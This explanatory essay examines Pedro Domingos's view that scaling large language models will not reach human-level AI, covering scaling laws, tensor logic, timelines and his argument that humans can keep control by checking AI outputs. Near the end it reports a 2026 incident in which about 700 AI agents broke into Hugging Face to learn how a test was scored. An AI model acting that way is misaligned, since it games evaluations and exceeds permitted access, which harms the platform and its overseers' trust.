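# Pedro Domingos's view that scaling large language models will not reach human-level AI

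## Who is Pedro Domingos, and what exactly does he claim?

Pedro Domingos is a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington. His field is machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. He argues that building ever bigger large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not produce human-level AI, and that new ideas are needed. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means a system with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human.

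Much of his research combines methods that other researchers kept apart. His best-known technical work is the Markov logic network, which gives each logical rule a numerical weight, so that breaking a rule makes a situation less probable instead of impossible. IEEE.tv's short professional biography, *Pedro Domingos*, credits him with helping to start several research fields, including statistical relational AI, which studies such combinations of logic and probability. In *Tensor Logic* (2025), which proposes a new programming language for AI, he acknowledges that formalisms like Markov logic are "hindered by the cost of inference", meaning that drawing conclusions from them takes too much computation.

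Outside the field, people know him mostly for *The Master Algorithm* (2015), a popular book about machine learning. In 2024 he published a novel, *2040: A Silicon Valley Satire*. According to the show notes for the London Futurists podcast episode *ChatGPT runs for president, with Pedro Domingos*, the novel ridicules Big Tech and American politics, and Domingos criticizes both exaggerated claims about today's AI and calls to restrict it.

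### What scaling is, and what a scaling law predicts

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers feed it huge amounts of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After training on trillions of words, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

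Scaling means improving such a model with more computation, more data and more parameters, while leaving the basic method alone. People who expect a lot from scaling point to scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how a model's prediction error falls as those inputs grow. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), a survey of research on the subject, credits them to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, among others. In its simplest form a scaling law looks like this:

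error = a × C^(−b)

C is the computation that goes into training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains. Halving the error takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times as much computation. The improvement is predictable but requires vastly more computation, so *How Far Are We From AGI* warns of diminishing returns.

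The error in the formula is error at predicting text. The formula doesn't measure abilities such as proving a theorem or running a business, and an 11% drop in error might bring a striking new skill or no noticeable one. To expect AGI from scaling laws, one has to believe both that the pattern will continue and that a low enough error on text amounts to human-level intelligence.

Domingos himself distinguished these two beliefs in a November 2024 podcast with Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. He said that if you hold both, a lot of investment makes sense, "but that may be wrong". He separately predicted that "we do not need a trillion dollars to reach AGI at all". The published excerpt, *The Best Way to Achieve AGI Is to Invent It* (Domingos and Casado, 2024), is short, but it is one of the places where he gives his position on scaling in his own words, and he puts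 it fairly mildly.

### Five tribes and one algorithm

His doubts about LLMs grow out of the picture of machine learning in *The Master Algorithm*. The book divides the field into five "tribes", each with its own idea of how learning works:

- Symbolists learn general rules from examples by running logical deduction backwards, getting from "Socrates is human" and "Socrates is mortal" to "humans are mortal".
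- Connectionists adjust the strengths of the connections between simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. Neural networks belong to this tribe, and so do LLMs.
- Evolutionaries keep a population of candidate programs, throw out the worst, and mutate and cross the rest over many generations.
- Bayesians give each hypothesis a probability and revise it by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in.
- Analogizers handle a new case by finding the most similar cases they have already seen.

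Domingos told Analytics India Magazine that each tribe thinks its own way is the only right one, when each is really "just a piece of the puzzle". His master algorithm is a single learning method that would unify all five and that he says "can learn anything". In the introduction to an interview with him, UC Irvine compares it to a grand unified theory in physics.

In these terms, people who believe that scaled-up LLMs will reach AGI believe that the connectionists already have the master algorithm and only need bigger computers. Domingos has seen other tribes lead the field. According to the show notes for a February 2025 episode of the podcast Eye on A.I. (2025), he traced its successive fashions, from symbolic AI in the 1980s to support vector machines, an analogizer method, in the 2000s, and suggested that the next big breakthrough may not come from neural networks.

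In KDnuggets' *5 Tribes of Machine Learning* (2015), a reader raised a mathematical objection to Domingos's idea of a master algorithm. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem shows that, averaged over all possible worlds, no learning algorithm does better than any other on cases it has not seen, which seems to rule out a universal learner. Domingos answered that his algorithm "only has to work in our world", whereas the theorem covers all possible worlds. He added that the algorithm would take in knowledge, such as logical formulas, as well as data.

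That answer shows that the theorem does not rule out a master algorithm, though it is not evidence that one exists. But anyone who believes in scaling can give the same answer, because an LLM also only has to work in our world. So Domingos can't use the theorem against LLMs, and he has to base his case on what they do and how they learn.

In April 2025, ten years after the book, the show notes for an episode of Eye on A.I. listed among its topics what the master algorithm means and "why we haven't found it yet".

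### How much is he claiming?

Domingos makes at least two claims about scaling, of very different strength, with a concession in between, though people often quote him as if he made only one. The fullest account of them is a write-up by Calum Chace, a writer on AI who interviewed him in 2023 for the London Futurists podcast. The wording is mostly Chace's, so the write-up is a good guide to Domingos's views but less reliable on how firmly he holds them.

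The modest claim is that scaling alone will not reach AGI. Some researchers see a "straight shot" from today's best deep learning systems to AGI, and Domingos "doubts this", according to Chace in *Should AI research be paused?* The show notes for the London Futurists podcast episode *Against pausing AI research* put it more bluntly, stating that scaling up deep learning won't get us to AGI, and neither will adding features from logical reasoning. Both are hosts' paraphrases of the same conversation, but "doubts" is much weaker than "won't". Chace's version is closer to the "may be wrong" of the following year.

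Domingos concedes that an LLM joined to other kinds of AI might be, in Chace's words, "widely perceived as an AGI", but he does not grant that it would be one. Public agreement that AGI has arrived would therefore not refute his view, because he has already allowed for it and would say that the public was mistaken. To prove him wrong, one would have to show that the system really has all of an adult's cognitive abilities, and people can argue for a long time about whether it has all of them.

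The much stronger claim is that even a hybrid of all five tribes would fall short, because something is missing that nobody has discovered. In the example Chace gives, a person who has seen a couple of pictures of one breed of dog can recognise many other breeds as dogs, and Domingos thinks that no tribe has a clear path to doing the same. He explains that AI is a young science that still relies on techniques borrowed from neuroscience, statistics and evolution, and that it will not mature until it has techniques of its own. Here too the two accounts differ in strength, since the show notes say only that unifying the tribes "may not be sufficient".

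The strong claim, that all five tribes together cannot reach AGI, implies the modest one, that scaling one of them cannot. The reverse does not hold, so an argument for the modest claim may not support the strong one. For example, if an LLM reached human level with the help of a built-in symbolic reasoning system, Domingos would have been right that scaling alone was not enough, but wrong that the field was missing something undiscovered.

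Most people take from *The Master Algorithm* the idea that progress requires uniting the five tribes. The strong claim also goes further than that, because it says that something beyond the tribes' ideas is still missing. The two are consistent, since unification can be necessary without being sufficient, but the strong claim would surprise a reader who finished the book expecting the five tribes' ideas to be enough.

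According to Chace, he grants that LLMs are "very good at learning" but complains that they also make things up. In his remark about the trillion dollars, he assumes that someone can build AGI. Chace also reports that he calls its economic value enormous, though his estimate of when it will arrive ranges from ten years to a thousand. He is bothered that almost everyone working on AGI is working on LLMs, which he thinks lowers the chance that anyone succeeds. He sees widening the field's focus as one of his main jobs.

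### Who agrees with him, and who does not

The modest claim has many well-known supporters. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. By January 2026 he had left Meta to found a company that builds "world models", systems that learn from video to predict what will happen next. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has campaigned since March 2022 against the idea that scale is all you need, as he recounts in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark of adaptability to new problems, wrote in a post reproduced as *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* that LLMs work by "memorize, fetch, apply". He argued that they can reach any level of skill at a task given the right training data, but cannot pick up new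 skills on the fly.

These people agree much more about the obstacle than about the remedy. LeCun's world models are still neural networks, so in Domingos's terms he is a connectionist who wants to improve connectionism, whereas Domingos thinks no single tribe's methods will be enough.

Some of the people who build LLMs also accept a version of the modest claim. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", and put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He defines AGI as having all human cognitive abilities, up to those of the greatest scientists and artists, which is as demanding as the definition Chace uses for Domingos. Sam Altman of OpenAI has since said that he bets "there is another new architecture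 to find", which would improve on the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. The quotation comes from *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, by Marcus, who is hardly neutral. Altman's bet that a better design exists is also weaker than an admission that the present one cannot reach AGI.

On the other side, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the same Davos meeting that AI models would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, as Kahn reported. The Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* accepts that LLMs may eventually need replacing but denies that this would change the forecast much. It argues that if scaling stalled, the leading labs would spend a few confused months trying alternatives they already have, and then progress would resume. This argument is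 compatible with Domingos's modest claim, but it contradicts his strong claim that the missing idea is one nobody has had yet.

The best measure of how common the doubt is among researchers is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, of its community for a report on the future of the field. AAAI asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% of those who answered said "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and about 20% were students (AAAI, 2025). Respondents chose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. Fewer than 475 people therefore probably answered the AGI question, and those who did probably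 had a particular interest in AGI. The answers date from early 2025 at the latest.

Taken literally, "current AI approaches" covers every tribe's current methods, not just LLMs. That would put the majority somewhere between Domingos's modest claim and his strong one, though many respondents may have had LLMs in mind. Another answer in the survey is closer to his outlook. AAAI reported that 61.8% of respondents thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques used to be symbolic, and symbolic techniques belong to a different tribe from LLMs.

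## Why does he think scaling falls short, and what would he build instead?

Domingos opposes betting on ever bigger LLMs mainly because he thinks they are unreliable, need too many examples, absorb nearly all of the field's effort and cost too much. Their unreliability is a reason to combine them with symbolic AI, which reasons by applying explicit logical rules to symbols, but his objection about examples applies to every existing method. His own proposal is tensor logic, a programming language that expresses neural networks and logical rules as the same kind of equation.

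### Reliability

LLMs make things up, and according to Chace, Domingos holds that symbolic systems don't, because they are reasoning systems. Training pushes an LLM to give high probability to the kind of text that people write, and a false sentence can look as much like that text as a true one. A symbolic system starts with facts and rules and derives only what follows from them, a property logicians call soundness. Soundness doesn't guarantee that the facts are correct, so if someone enters the wrong father for Bob, the system will validly derive the wrong grandfather.

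The best reply is that sound reasoning has serious limitations. In the lecture *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models*, Van den Broeck (2025), who works on symbolic methods himself, describes symbolic reasoning as "correct on all problems" but limited in scope and intractable, meaning that the computation becomes infeasible as problems grow. He describes LLM reasoning as correct on many problems, with unlimited scope. A logic program can't summarise a contract until someone has translated the contract into facts and rules. People are also right about many things but not all, so human-level AI can't require perfect soundness. LLMs still make errors a careful adult would not, but this is a difference of degree that better training might reduce.

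Cook (2025), a scientist at Amazon Web Services, writes in *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic* that hallucination is "fundamental to how transformer-based language models work", so more scale may not get rid of it. He also calls hallucination the models' greatest asset, because it is how they connect distant ideas. He proposes adding mathematical logic. For example, an LLM can write a proof in a formal language, and a separate program can check every step. If Cook is right, that supports Domingos's modest claim but not his stronger one, since LLMs and proof checkers both exist already.

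### Learning from a few examples

The stronger claim depends more on the dog example, in which a person learns from a couple of pictures. A defender of scaling can answer that the person has already spent years looking at animals, furniture and faces, with a brain that evolution shaped for the job. So the fair comparison is with a trained LLM, which can often learn an invented word or an unfamiliar format from one or two examples in its prompt.

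That reply has merit, but it doesn't explain the years of preparation. No child hears anything like the trillions of words used to train an LLM. It is less clear whether this matters for AGI. A system with all of an adult's abilities would be AGI however much text it had been trained on. Heavy use of data is an obstacle only where data are scarce, or if it is a symptom of the failure Chollet alleges, an inability to learn new skills on the fly.

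Domingos uses the dog example against all five tribes, so it is an argument for basic research on learning, not for preferring symbolic AI or a hybrid to an LLM.

One of Domingos's theorems seems to give only limited support to his case against scaling. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, considered networks trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure of repeatedly adjusting the parameters in the direction that reduces error. He proved that, as the adjustments become very small, the trained network's output for an input x takes the form y = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b. Here K measures how similar x is to the training example xᵢ, aᵢ is that example's weight, and b is the network's output before training. So the network predicts by weighted similarity to examples it has seen. Domingos took this to help explain why networks can fail badly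 on inputs far from their training data, and wrote that "we may need entirely new approaches" to learning representations. The paper does not discuss LLMs, however, and *Tensor Logic*, in which he does criticise them, does not cite it. Nor does the theorem limit networks to inputs that look like their training data. His K counts two inputs as similar when the same parameter changes affect the network's output on both, so inputs that look nothing alike can be close. He also acknowledges that the weights vary with the input, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine, and Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found such weights hard to interpret. They did find that networks learning to recover a shape from its boundary could not extrapolate to shapes very different from the training ones, but that task is very different from working with language.

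### Nearly everyone works on the same method

Domingos's complaint about the field's narrow focus amounts to a warning about a local optimum, a solution that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall. A hiker in fog who only walks uphill will get stuck on top of some hill, where every step leads down, even if a mountain stands across the valley. Similarly, a new method will nearly always perform worse at first than a highly refined LLM. If every lab then goes back to refining its LLM, nobody finds out how good the new method could have become.

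The opposing view is that scaling still brings progress. *AI in 2030*, a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, opens its introduction by stating that "compute scaling is the key to AI progress", though it counts algorithms and data as important too. On that view, spreading researchers and chips over five tribes would slow progress. The labs may also have alternatives in reserve, as the Astral Codex Ten post argued.

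The fog metaphor is a weak argument that LLMs will fail, because a hiker on a foggy hilltop can't know whether there is a mountain. It is still a sound argument for funding other research, which doesn't require Domingos to know. Even someone who gives LLMs a 70% chance of reaching AGI might want a good number of people working on other approaches in case LLMs fall short.

### What a logarithm costs

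Domingos's argument about money has two parts. In the 2024 podcast, he predicted that AGI will not take a trillion dollars and concluded that spending that much on it would be "a very bad investment". He expected someone to find a cheaper route, but the published excerpt does not describe one. In a September 2025 post on X, he wrote, "If intelligence is the log of compute, AI is doomed."

The post echoes a line by Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who announced a giant data center in Wisconsin with the words "If intelligence is the log of compute… it starts with a lot of compute!" Both lines assume a relation like this:

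intelligence = k × log₁₀(C)

C is the amount of computation and k is a constant. Multiplying C by 10 adds 1 to the logarithm and therefore k to intelligence, so each equal gain takes ten times the computation of the one before. If a training run costs $100 million and the price of computation stays the same, a run that gains one more k of intelligence costs $1 billion, and a run that gains four costs $1 trillion.

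The slogan follows from the scaling law error = a × C^(−b), where C is computation, if intelligence means how far the logarithm of the error has fallen. Taking logarithms gives −log(error) = b × log(C) − log(a), so intelligence in this sense grows as the logarithm of computation. But this error measures how well a model predicts text, which may be a poor measure of intelligence.

Nadella drew the opposite conclusion from the same logarithm. If computation grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and he wrote that training needs "compute at exponential scale". So the two men disagree about how long the exponential growth can last. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computation at nearly $10 billion a quarter and growing fourfold a year. At that rate it would pass a trillion dollars a year in a little over two years. Spending can't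 keep growing like that for long, though better chips will provide more computation per dollar.

The strongest evidence against the post is the rapid fall in prices. For Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a score is new, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. The rate also varies by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and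 3.23-fold on another.

These figures measure the cost of reaching a fixed score with an already trained model, not the cost of training a more capable one, which is what Domingos's post is about. Total spending can rise steeply while the price of any given ability falls sharply, and that is roughly what is happening.

Still, the figures weaken the post's argument. The logarithm describes a fixed method, but the method keeps changing. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score fell six times faster than the cost of computation, so cheaper chips can't explain most of the drop. Some of it probably comes from competition between sellers, and much of the rest from better models. Domingos could fairly reply that better models come from new ideas, which he has been asking for. But these ideas improved LLMs rather than replacing them. He could turn out to be right that AGI will cost less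 than a trillion dollars, but because LLMs became cheap, not because the different approach he expected replaced them.

### Tensor logic

His alternative starts from the observation that neural networks and logical rules can be written in the same notation. Both can be expressed using tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of indices. A list has one index, and a table has two. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplying tensors together and summing the results over a shared index, an operation called Einstein summation. *Tensor Logic* points out that applying a logical rule is the same operation on tensors that contain only 0s and 1s.

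The paper's example is the rule that x is an aunt of z if x is a sister of y and y is a parent of z. Take three people, Ann, Ben and Cora, where Ann is Ben's sister and Ben is Cora's father. The table Sister has a row and a column for each person, with a 1 in row Ann, column Ben, and 0 in the other eight cells. The table Parent has a 1 in row Ben, column Cora, and 0 everywhere else. To find out whether Ann is Cora's aunt, go through every person who could be y, multiply the two entries, and add:

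Aunt[Ann, Cora] = Sister[Ann, Ann] × Parent[Ann, Cora] + Sister[Ann, Ben] × Parent[Ben, Cora] + Sister[Ann, Cora] × Parent[Cora, Cora]

= 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

So Ann is Cora's aunt. Multiplication expresses "and", because a product is 1 only if both entries are 1, and the sum expresses "there is some y". For Ben and Cora the calculation gives 0 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0, so Ben is not her aunt. In a rule such as "x and z have a friend in common", several people can be y, so the sum can exceed 1. A step function then turns any positive sum into 1.

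Replacing the 0s and 1s with arbitrary numbers, and the step function with a smoother one, turns the same line of code into a layer of a neural network. Domingos writes out an LLM's transformer network in about a dozen such equations. He also writes equations of this kind for kernel machines and for the probability models that Bayesians use. He thus covers four of his five tribes, but gives no equations for the evolutionaries. One program can therefore combine hand-written rules with learned parameters, and the method that trains neural networks can in principle adjust all of it.

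### From deduction to analogy

In the proposal, a setting called temperature controls how far a program applies conclusions about one object to similar objects. In a neural network, each object has an embedding, a list of numbers learned from data, and similar objects get similar embeddings. Suppose a program contains the fact that spaniels shed hair but no facts about the hair of setters. At a high temperature, it applies the conclusion about spaniels to setters in proportion to how similar their embeddings are. At temperature zero, it treats each object as similar only to itself, so it concludes only what its facts and rules imply. Each rule can have its own temperature, zero for a mathematical truth and higher for a rule that gathers weak evidence.

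Domingos applies a sigmoid function to each equation, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)), where T is the temperature. As printed, the function sends every positive number to 1 as T approaches zero, so a setter and a spaniel with a similarity of 0.6 would count as the same thing, whereas strict deduction should treat them as different. A small fix is to subtract a threshold higher than the similarity of any two different objects. Domingos uses thresholds elsewhere in the paper and may be assuming one here.

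He claims that reasoning of this kind is "immune to hallucinations at sufficiently low temperature", whereas LLMs may hallucinate even at zero temperature. Temperature means something different for LLMs, where it controls how randomly the model picks its next word. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, which can still be part of a false sentence.

With exact 0/1 tables, the claim holds as it does for any sound logic. The program draws only conclusions that follow from its facts, but a false fact can still lead to a false conclusion. Storing facts as embeddings reintroduces some error. In the paper's simplest case, a program stores a set of N objects with random embeddings as one list of D numbers, and the noise in checking whether something belongs to the set has a standard deviation of √(N/D). With 100 objects and 10,000 numbers, that is 0.1, small enough to tell a 0 from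 a 1 almost every time. With 10,000 objects, it is 1, as large as the difference between 0 and 1. To reduce the error, Domingos proposes using longer embeddings and periodically converting results back to 0s and 1s.

Lowering the temperature also limits what the program can infer, and at zero it can infer nothing about setters. Getting the breadth that makes LLMs useful requires raising the temperature, and then the program can make mistakes when it reasons by analogy. Van den Broeck's trade-off between correctness and scope remains, although being able to set it for each rule would be a real advantage if it worked.

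### Has anyone shown that it works?

The 2025 paper shows that the notation can express these methods but reports no experiments. It sketches two approaches to large problems, handing sparse tables to a database engine or compressing them to run on graphics chips. It lists a direct implementation for such chips as a next step. A 2026 version of *Tensor Logic*, prepared for the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, adds a comparison with Markov logic but still has no experiments.

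Shah and Zadrozny (2026), in *Implementing Tensor Logic*, ran what they call the first empirical validation of tensor logic, with encouragement and feedback from Domingos. They first tested strict deduction. They gave a program 1,727 parent-child links among 1,972 people in the Bible, and it applied the ancestor rule until it found no new relationships. After 74 rounds it had 33,945 ancestor relationships, which passed their checks, including that nobody was their own ancestor. They then trained embeddings on which capital belongs to which country and which country to which continent. The training data didn't link capitals directly to continents, but the program gave the correct continent for all seven capitals they tested.

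Their hardest test used FB15k-237, a standard collection of facts about 14,541 entities, from which a program has to predict missing facts. The usual score averages 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Tensor logic scored 0.307, against 0.478 for the best current methods. On a separate set of 1,000 questions that required chaining two facts, it ranked the right answer first 24% of the time. Shah and Zadrozny set out only to test whether the construction works, and it does. But the learned, analogical mode, which would have to compete with LLMs, is far from reliable on realistic data. They did not compare it with an LLM or test for hallucination. The only logic they used was Datalog, a simple rule language that covers a small part of symbolic reasoning.

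An anonymous reviewer for Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence was much harsher, rating the submission "Bad" and finding nothing new in it. The reviewer pointed to earlier systems including TensorLog, which from 2016 turned Datalog rules into trainable tensor operations. This is one reviewer's opinion, and the reviewer used AI to compile the list of earlier work. The language could be useful without being new, but a lack of novelty would weaken the paper's opening argument that AI is held back because researchers haven't found the right language for it. If researchers have had the central idea for ten years, and LLMs have made their progress without it, the lack of such a language probably wasn't the main obstacle.

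## How does he get from this to long timelines and little existential risk?

Domingos gave his fullest account of timing and risk in the 2023 London Futurists interview, while AI researchers were arguing over an open letter calling for a pause in development. Asked when AGI might arrive, he said "a hundred years – give or take an order of magnitude", which Chace spells out as ten to a thousand years. Chace also reports that Domingos thought AGI could conceivably arrive within ten years, but considered this about as likely as being struck by lightning, which he doesn't worry about at all.

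### Do the hundred years and the lightning fit together?

That depends on what he meant by "give or take". If ten years is a strict minimum, the chance of AGI before then is zero, which is hard to reconcile with "conceivably".

Scientists more often use the phrase for a typical error. Suppose it means one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, where 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Ten years is then one standard deviation below the middle, so under a normal distribution the chance of AGI within ten years would be about 16%.

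A person's chance of being struck by lightning in ten years is far below one in 10,000. For the chance of AGI within ten years to be even as low as one in 10,000, ten years would have to lie about 3.7 standard deviations below the middle. One standard deviation would then be a factor of a little under two, which corresponds to an answer of something like "between 54 and 186 years".

Chace calls the hundred-year answer neat, and Domingos may have meant it partly as a joke about how little anyone knows. It is sensible as an admission of ignorance. But his lightning comparison implies great confidence, which he needs if he wants to tell people not to worry about the next ten years. A one-in-six chance would be worth worrying about, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

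### From missing ideas to a long wait

A person can agree with Domingos that scaling won't reach AGI and still expect AGI soon. To expect a long timeline, they must also believe that the missing ideas will take a long time to find.

In Chace's account, Domingos believes this because science doesn't advance at a steady rate. Periods of rapid progress, like the one AI was in when he spoke, usually alternate with periods in which relatively little happens. He adds that our own creativity determines how long the slow periods last, and he likes the computer scientist Alan Kay's saying that the best way to predict the future is to invent it. If breakthroughs come irregularly, the next one could come next year or decades from now, so this argument seems only to widen the range of possible dates.

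In 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated how long the next major AI idea would take. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long as it already has. The transformer was nine years old, so the next idea of that importance should take about nine more years. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was sixteen years old, so the next idea as important as deep learning should take about sixteen. He gave a 25% chance that an idea as big as the transformer would arrive within three years, and the same chance that one as big as deep learning would arrive within five.

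Alexander gives no formula, but a standard version of the rule reproduces his figures:

chance of waiting longer than t years = A / (A + t)

Here A is the number of years since the last comparable discovery. With A = 9 and t = 3, the chance of a longer wait is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves 25% for a shorter one. The same formula, applied to the dates in his history of the field, gives these chances of a comparable discovery within ten years:

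| Last comparable discovery | Years before 2026 | Chance of another within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 14% |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 | about 13% |

Alexander was answering people like LeCun and Marcus, who think the field went wrong at LLMs. Domingos's strong claim requires something more fundamental, since he thinks all five tribes together lack the necessary idea. The bottom of the table therefore probably suits him best, and its 13% is close to the 16% from his own "order of magnitude". His hundred-year answer survives this test fairly well, but the lightning comparison fails it, because a chance of one in 10,000 would require the last comparable discovery to be about 100,000 years old.

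These figures are rough, because each row rests on a single date and Alexander chose which discoveries to count. AGI might also need several new ideas, one after another, which would take longer. Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries have already been made, and replies that fields also gain researchers over time, which in practice has kept the intervals about constant. He also thinks labs could exploit a new idea quickly, because the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up, and the labs already have the computers. That assumes the new method can make good use of those computers.

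Alexander concedes that leading labs won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works, which is much the same as Domingos's complaint that everyone works on LLMs. This helps Domingos, because if the labs neglect alternatives, the next big idea may well come later than the rule suggests. But Alexander also expects AI itself to speed up research, and there are signs of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far Anthropic's models were accelerating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If creativity sets the length of fallow periods, as Domingos holds, AI that contributes to research could shorten them, even if it is an LLM that will never become AGI.

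### The pause letter

How much a short timeline should worry anyone depends on two things:

chance of catastrophe from AGI within ten years = chance of AGI within ten years × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

If the first factor is 16% and the second is, for illustration, 5%, their product is 0.8%, or one in 125. If the lightning comparison were right, the first factor alone would make the product negligible. Otherwise Domingos has to show that the second factor is tiny, and he can't do that by appealing to his doubts about scaling.

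Domingos mixes the two in his objections to the letter, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023 to call for a six-month moratorium on developing advanced AI. He called it "an April Fools' joke that came out a few days early". According to Chace, he thought the alarm was out of all proportion to what AI could then do, and was shocked that genuine experts had signed. He ridiculed the idea that LLMs would soon make civilisation spin out of control by flooding the internet with misinformation or destroying all jobs. He also found it absurd to think that experts and regulators could make AI safe beyond reasonable doubt in six months, when people still disagree about how to regulate the web after more than thirty years.

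The point about regulators is a good objection to a six-month pause, but if governments are that slow, anyone who expects AGI soon has more reason to worry about the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Chace presents as the leading advocate of a third position in the debate, could accept the objection because he wants a strictly enforced ban on further research until someone can assure safety, which he thinks could take a long time.

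### What depends on the scaling claim

Only two of Domingos's reasons for not worrying much about existential risk depend on his view of LLMs. One is that current systems are nowhere near AGI. The other is that AGI, when it comes, is likely to be so unlike today's AI that work on its dangers now might be useless. He still thinks it is worthwhile for some people to work on existential risk, but not for a majority.

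METR's review of Anthropic's models gives some support to the first of these. The evaluators thought the models might have crossed the early warning threshold, but they agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from them were low. They had seen a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a good deal of other non-public data.

Domingos can cite this as independent support for his view that people overestimate the danger of current systems. But the judgement covers one company's models in July 2026, and if those had already crossed a threshold meant as an early warning, the risk may not stay low for long. The judgement also doesn't support his separate claim that humans will stay in control of powerful AI. And a system doesn't need all of an adult's abilities to be dangerous. An AI that is superhuman at breaking into computers but very bad at raising a child isn't AGI, but it could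 still do enormous damage.

The argument that safety work may be wasted follows from his strong claim. Methods for inspecting and training LLMs will carry over, at least in part, if LLMs grow into AGI, but many may not if AGI comes from an idea that nobody has had. Some safety questions don't depend on the design, though, such as how to specify a goal or how to check the work of a system that knows more than its checker. Domingos himself answers these questions for AI of any kind when he argues that humans will stay in control, and if he can do that before anyone knows what AGI will look like, safety researchers can too.

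### Stupid AI and bad actors

Domingos thinks the letter's signatories were worrying about the wrong problems. In Chace's summary, people assume that because GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, has read the entire web, it is as smart as a person who had done the same, but it is actually stupid. Such a system does harm when it makes bad judgements about who gets a loan or who goes to jail, and the solution is to make it smarter. The other near-term danger is criminals and hostile governments, who will improve their AI whatever everyone else does. Holding back better-intentioned developers would therefore be like forbidding faster police cars while criminals drive ever faster ones.

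He concludes that governments should not interfere with AI development. In the show notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *AI should NOT be regulated at all!* (2024), the host describes him as arguing for faster AI development.

None of this requires LLMs to fall short of AGI, and the police-car argument becomes more urgent the faster AI improves. It assumes that better AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. That may be true of finding flaws in software, but it is much less obvious for designing a pathogen, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than the disease takes to spread.

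An incident in July 2026 does not fit his two categories well. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how a test they were taking was scored. No bad actor had told them to do it. Domingos could call this stupid AI, and he would be partly right, because the agents were wrong about how the scoring worked, but they cooperated too well for stupidity to be the whole explanation. Making such agents smarter would not by itself make them less willing to break in.

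### Is checking easy?

Domingos's argument about control matters most, because it would hold even if AGI arrived next year. He thinks humans will always control an AI's objective function, the goal it works towards, because humans write it. The AI may develop unwritten sub-objectives, but people can continuously check its outputs against the constraints they have set. He told the podcast that "solving AI problems is exponentially hard, but checking the solutions is easy", and concluded that powerful AI doesn't imply a loss of human control.

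For some problems he is plainly right. One example is a puzzle with 100 statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "statement 1 is true, or statement 2 is false, or statement 7 is true". There are 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations to try, but checking a proposed answer takes only one pass through the list. Theorists call this problem 3-SAT, and many assumed that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of statements. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts how AI refuted that assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. The result weakens the formal version of "exponentially hard" but leaves open whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. In practice little has changed. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated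 that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

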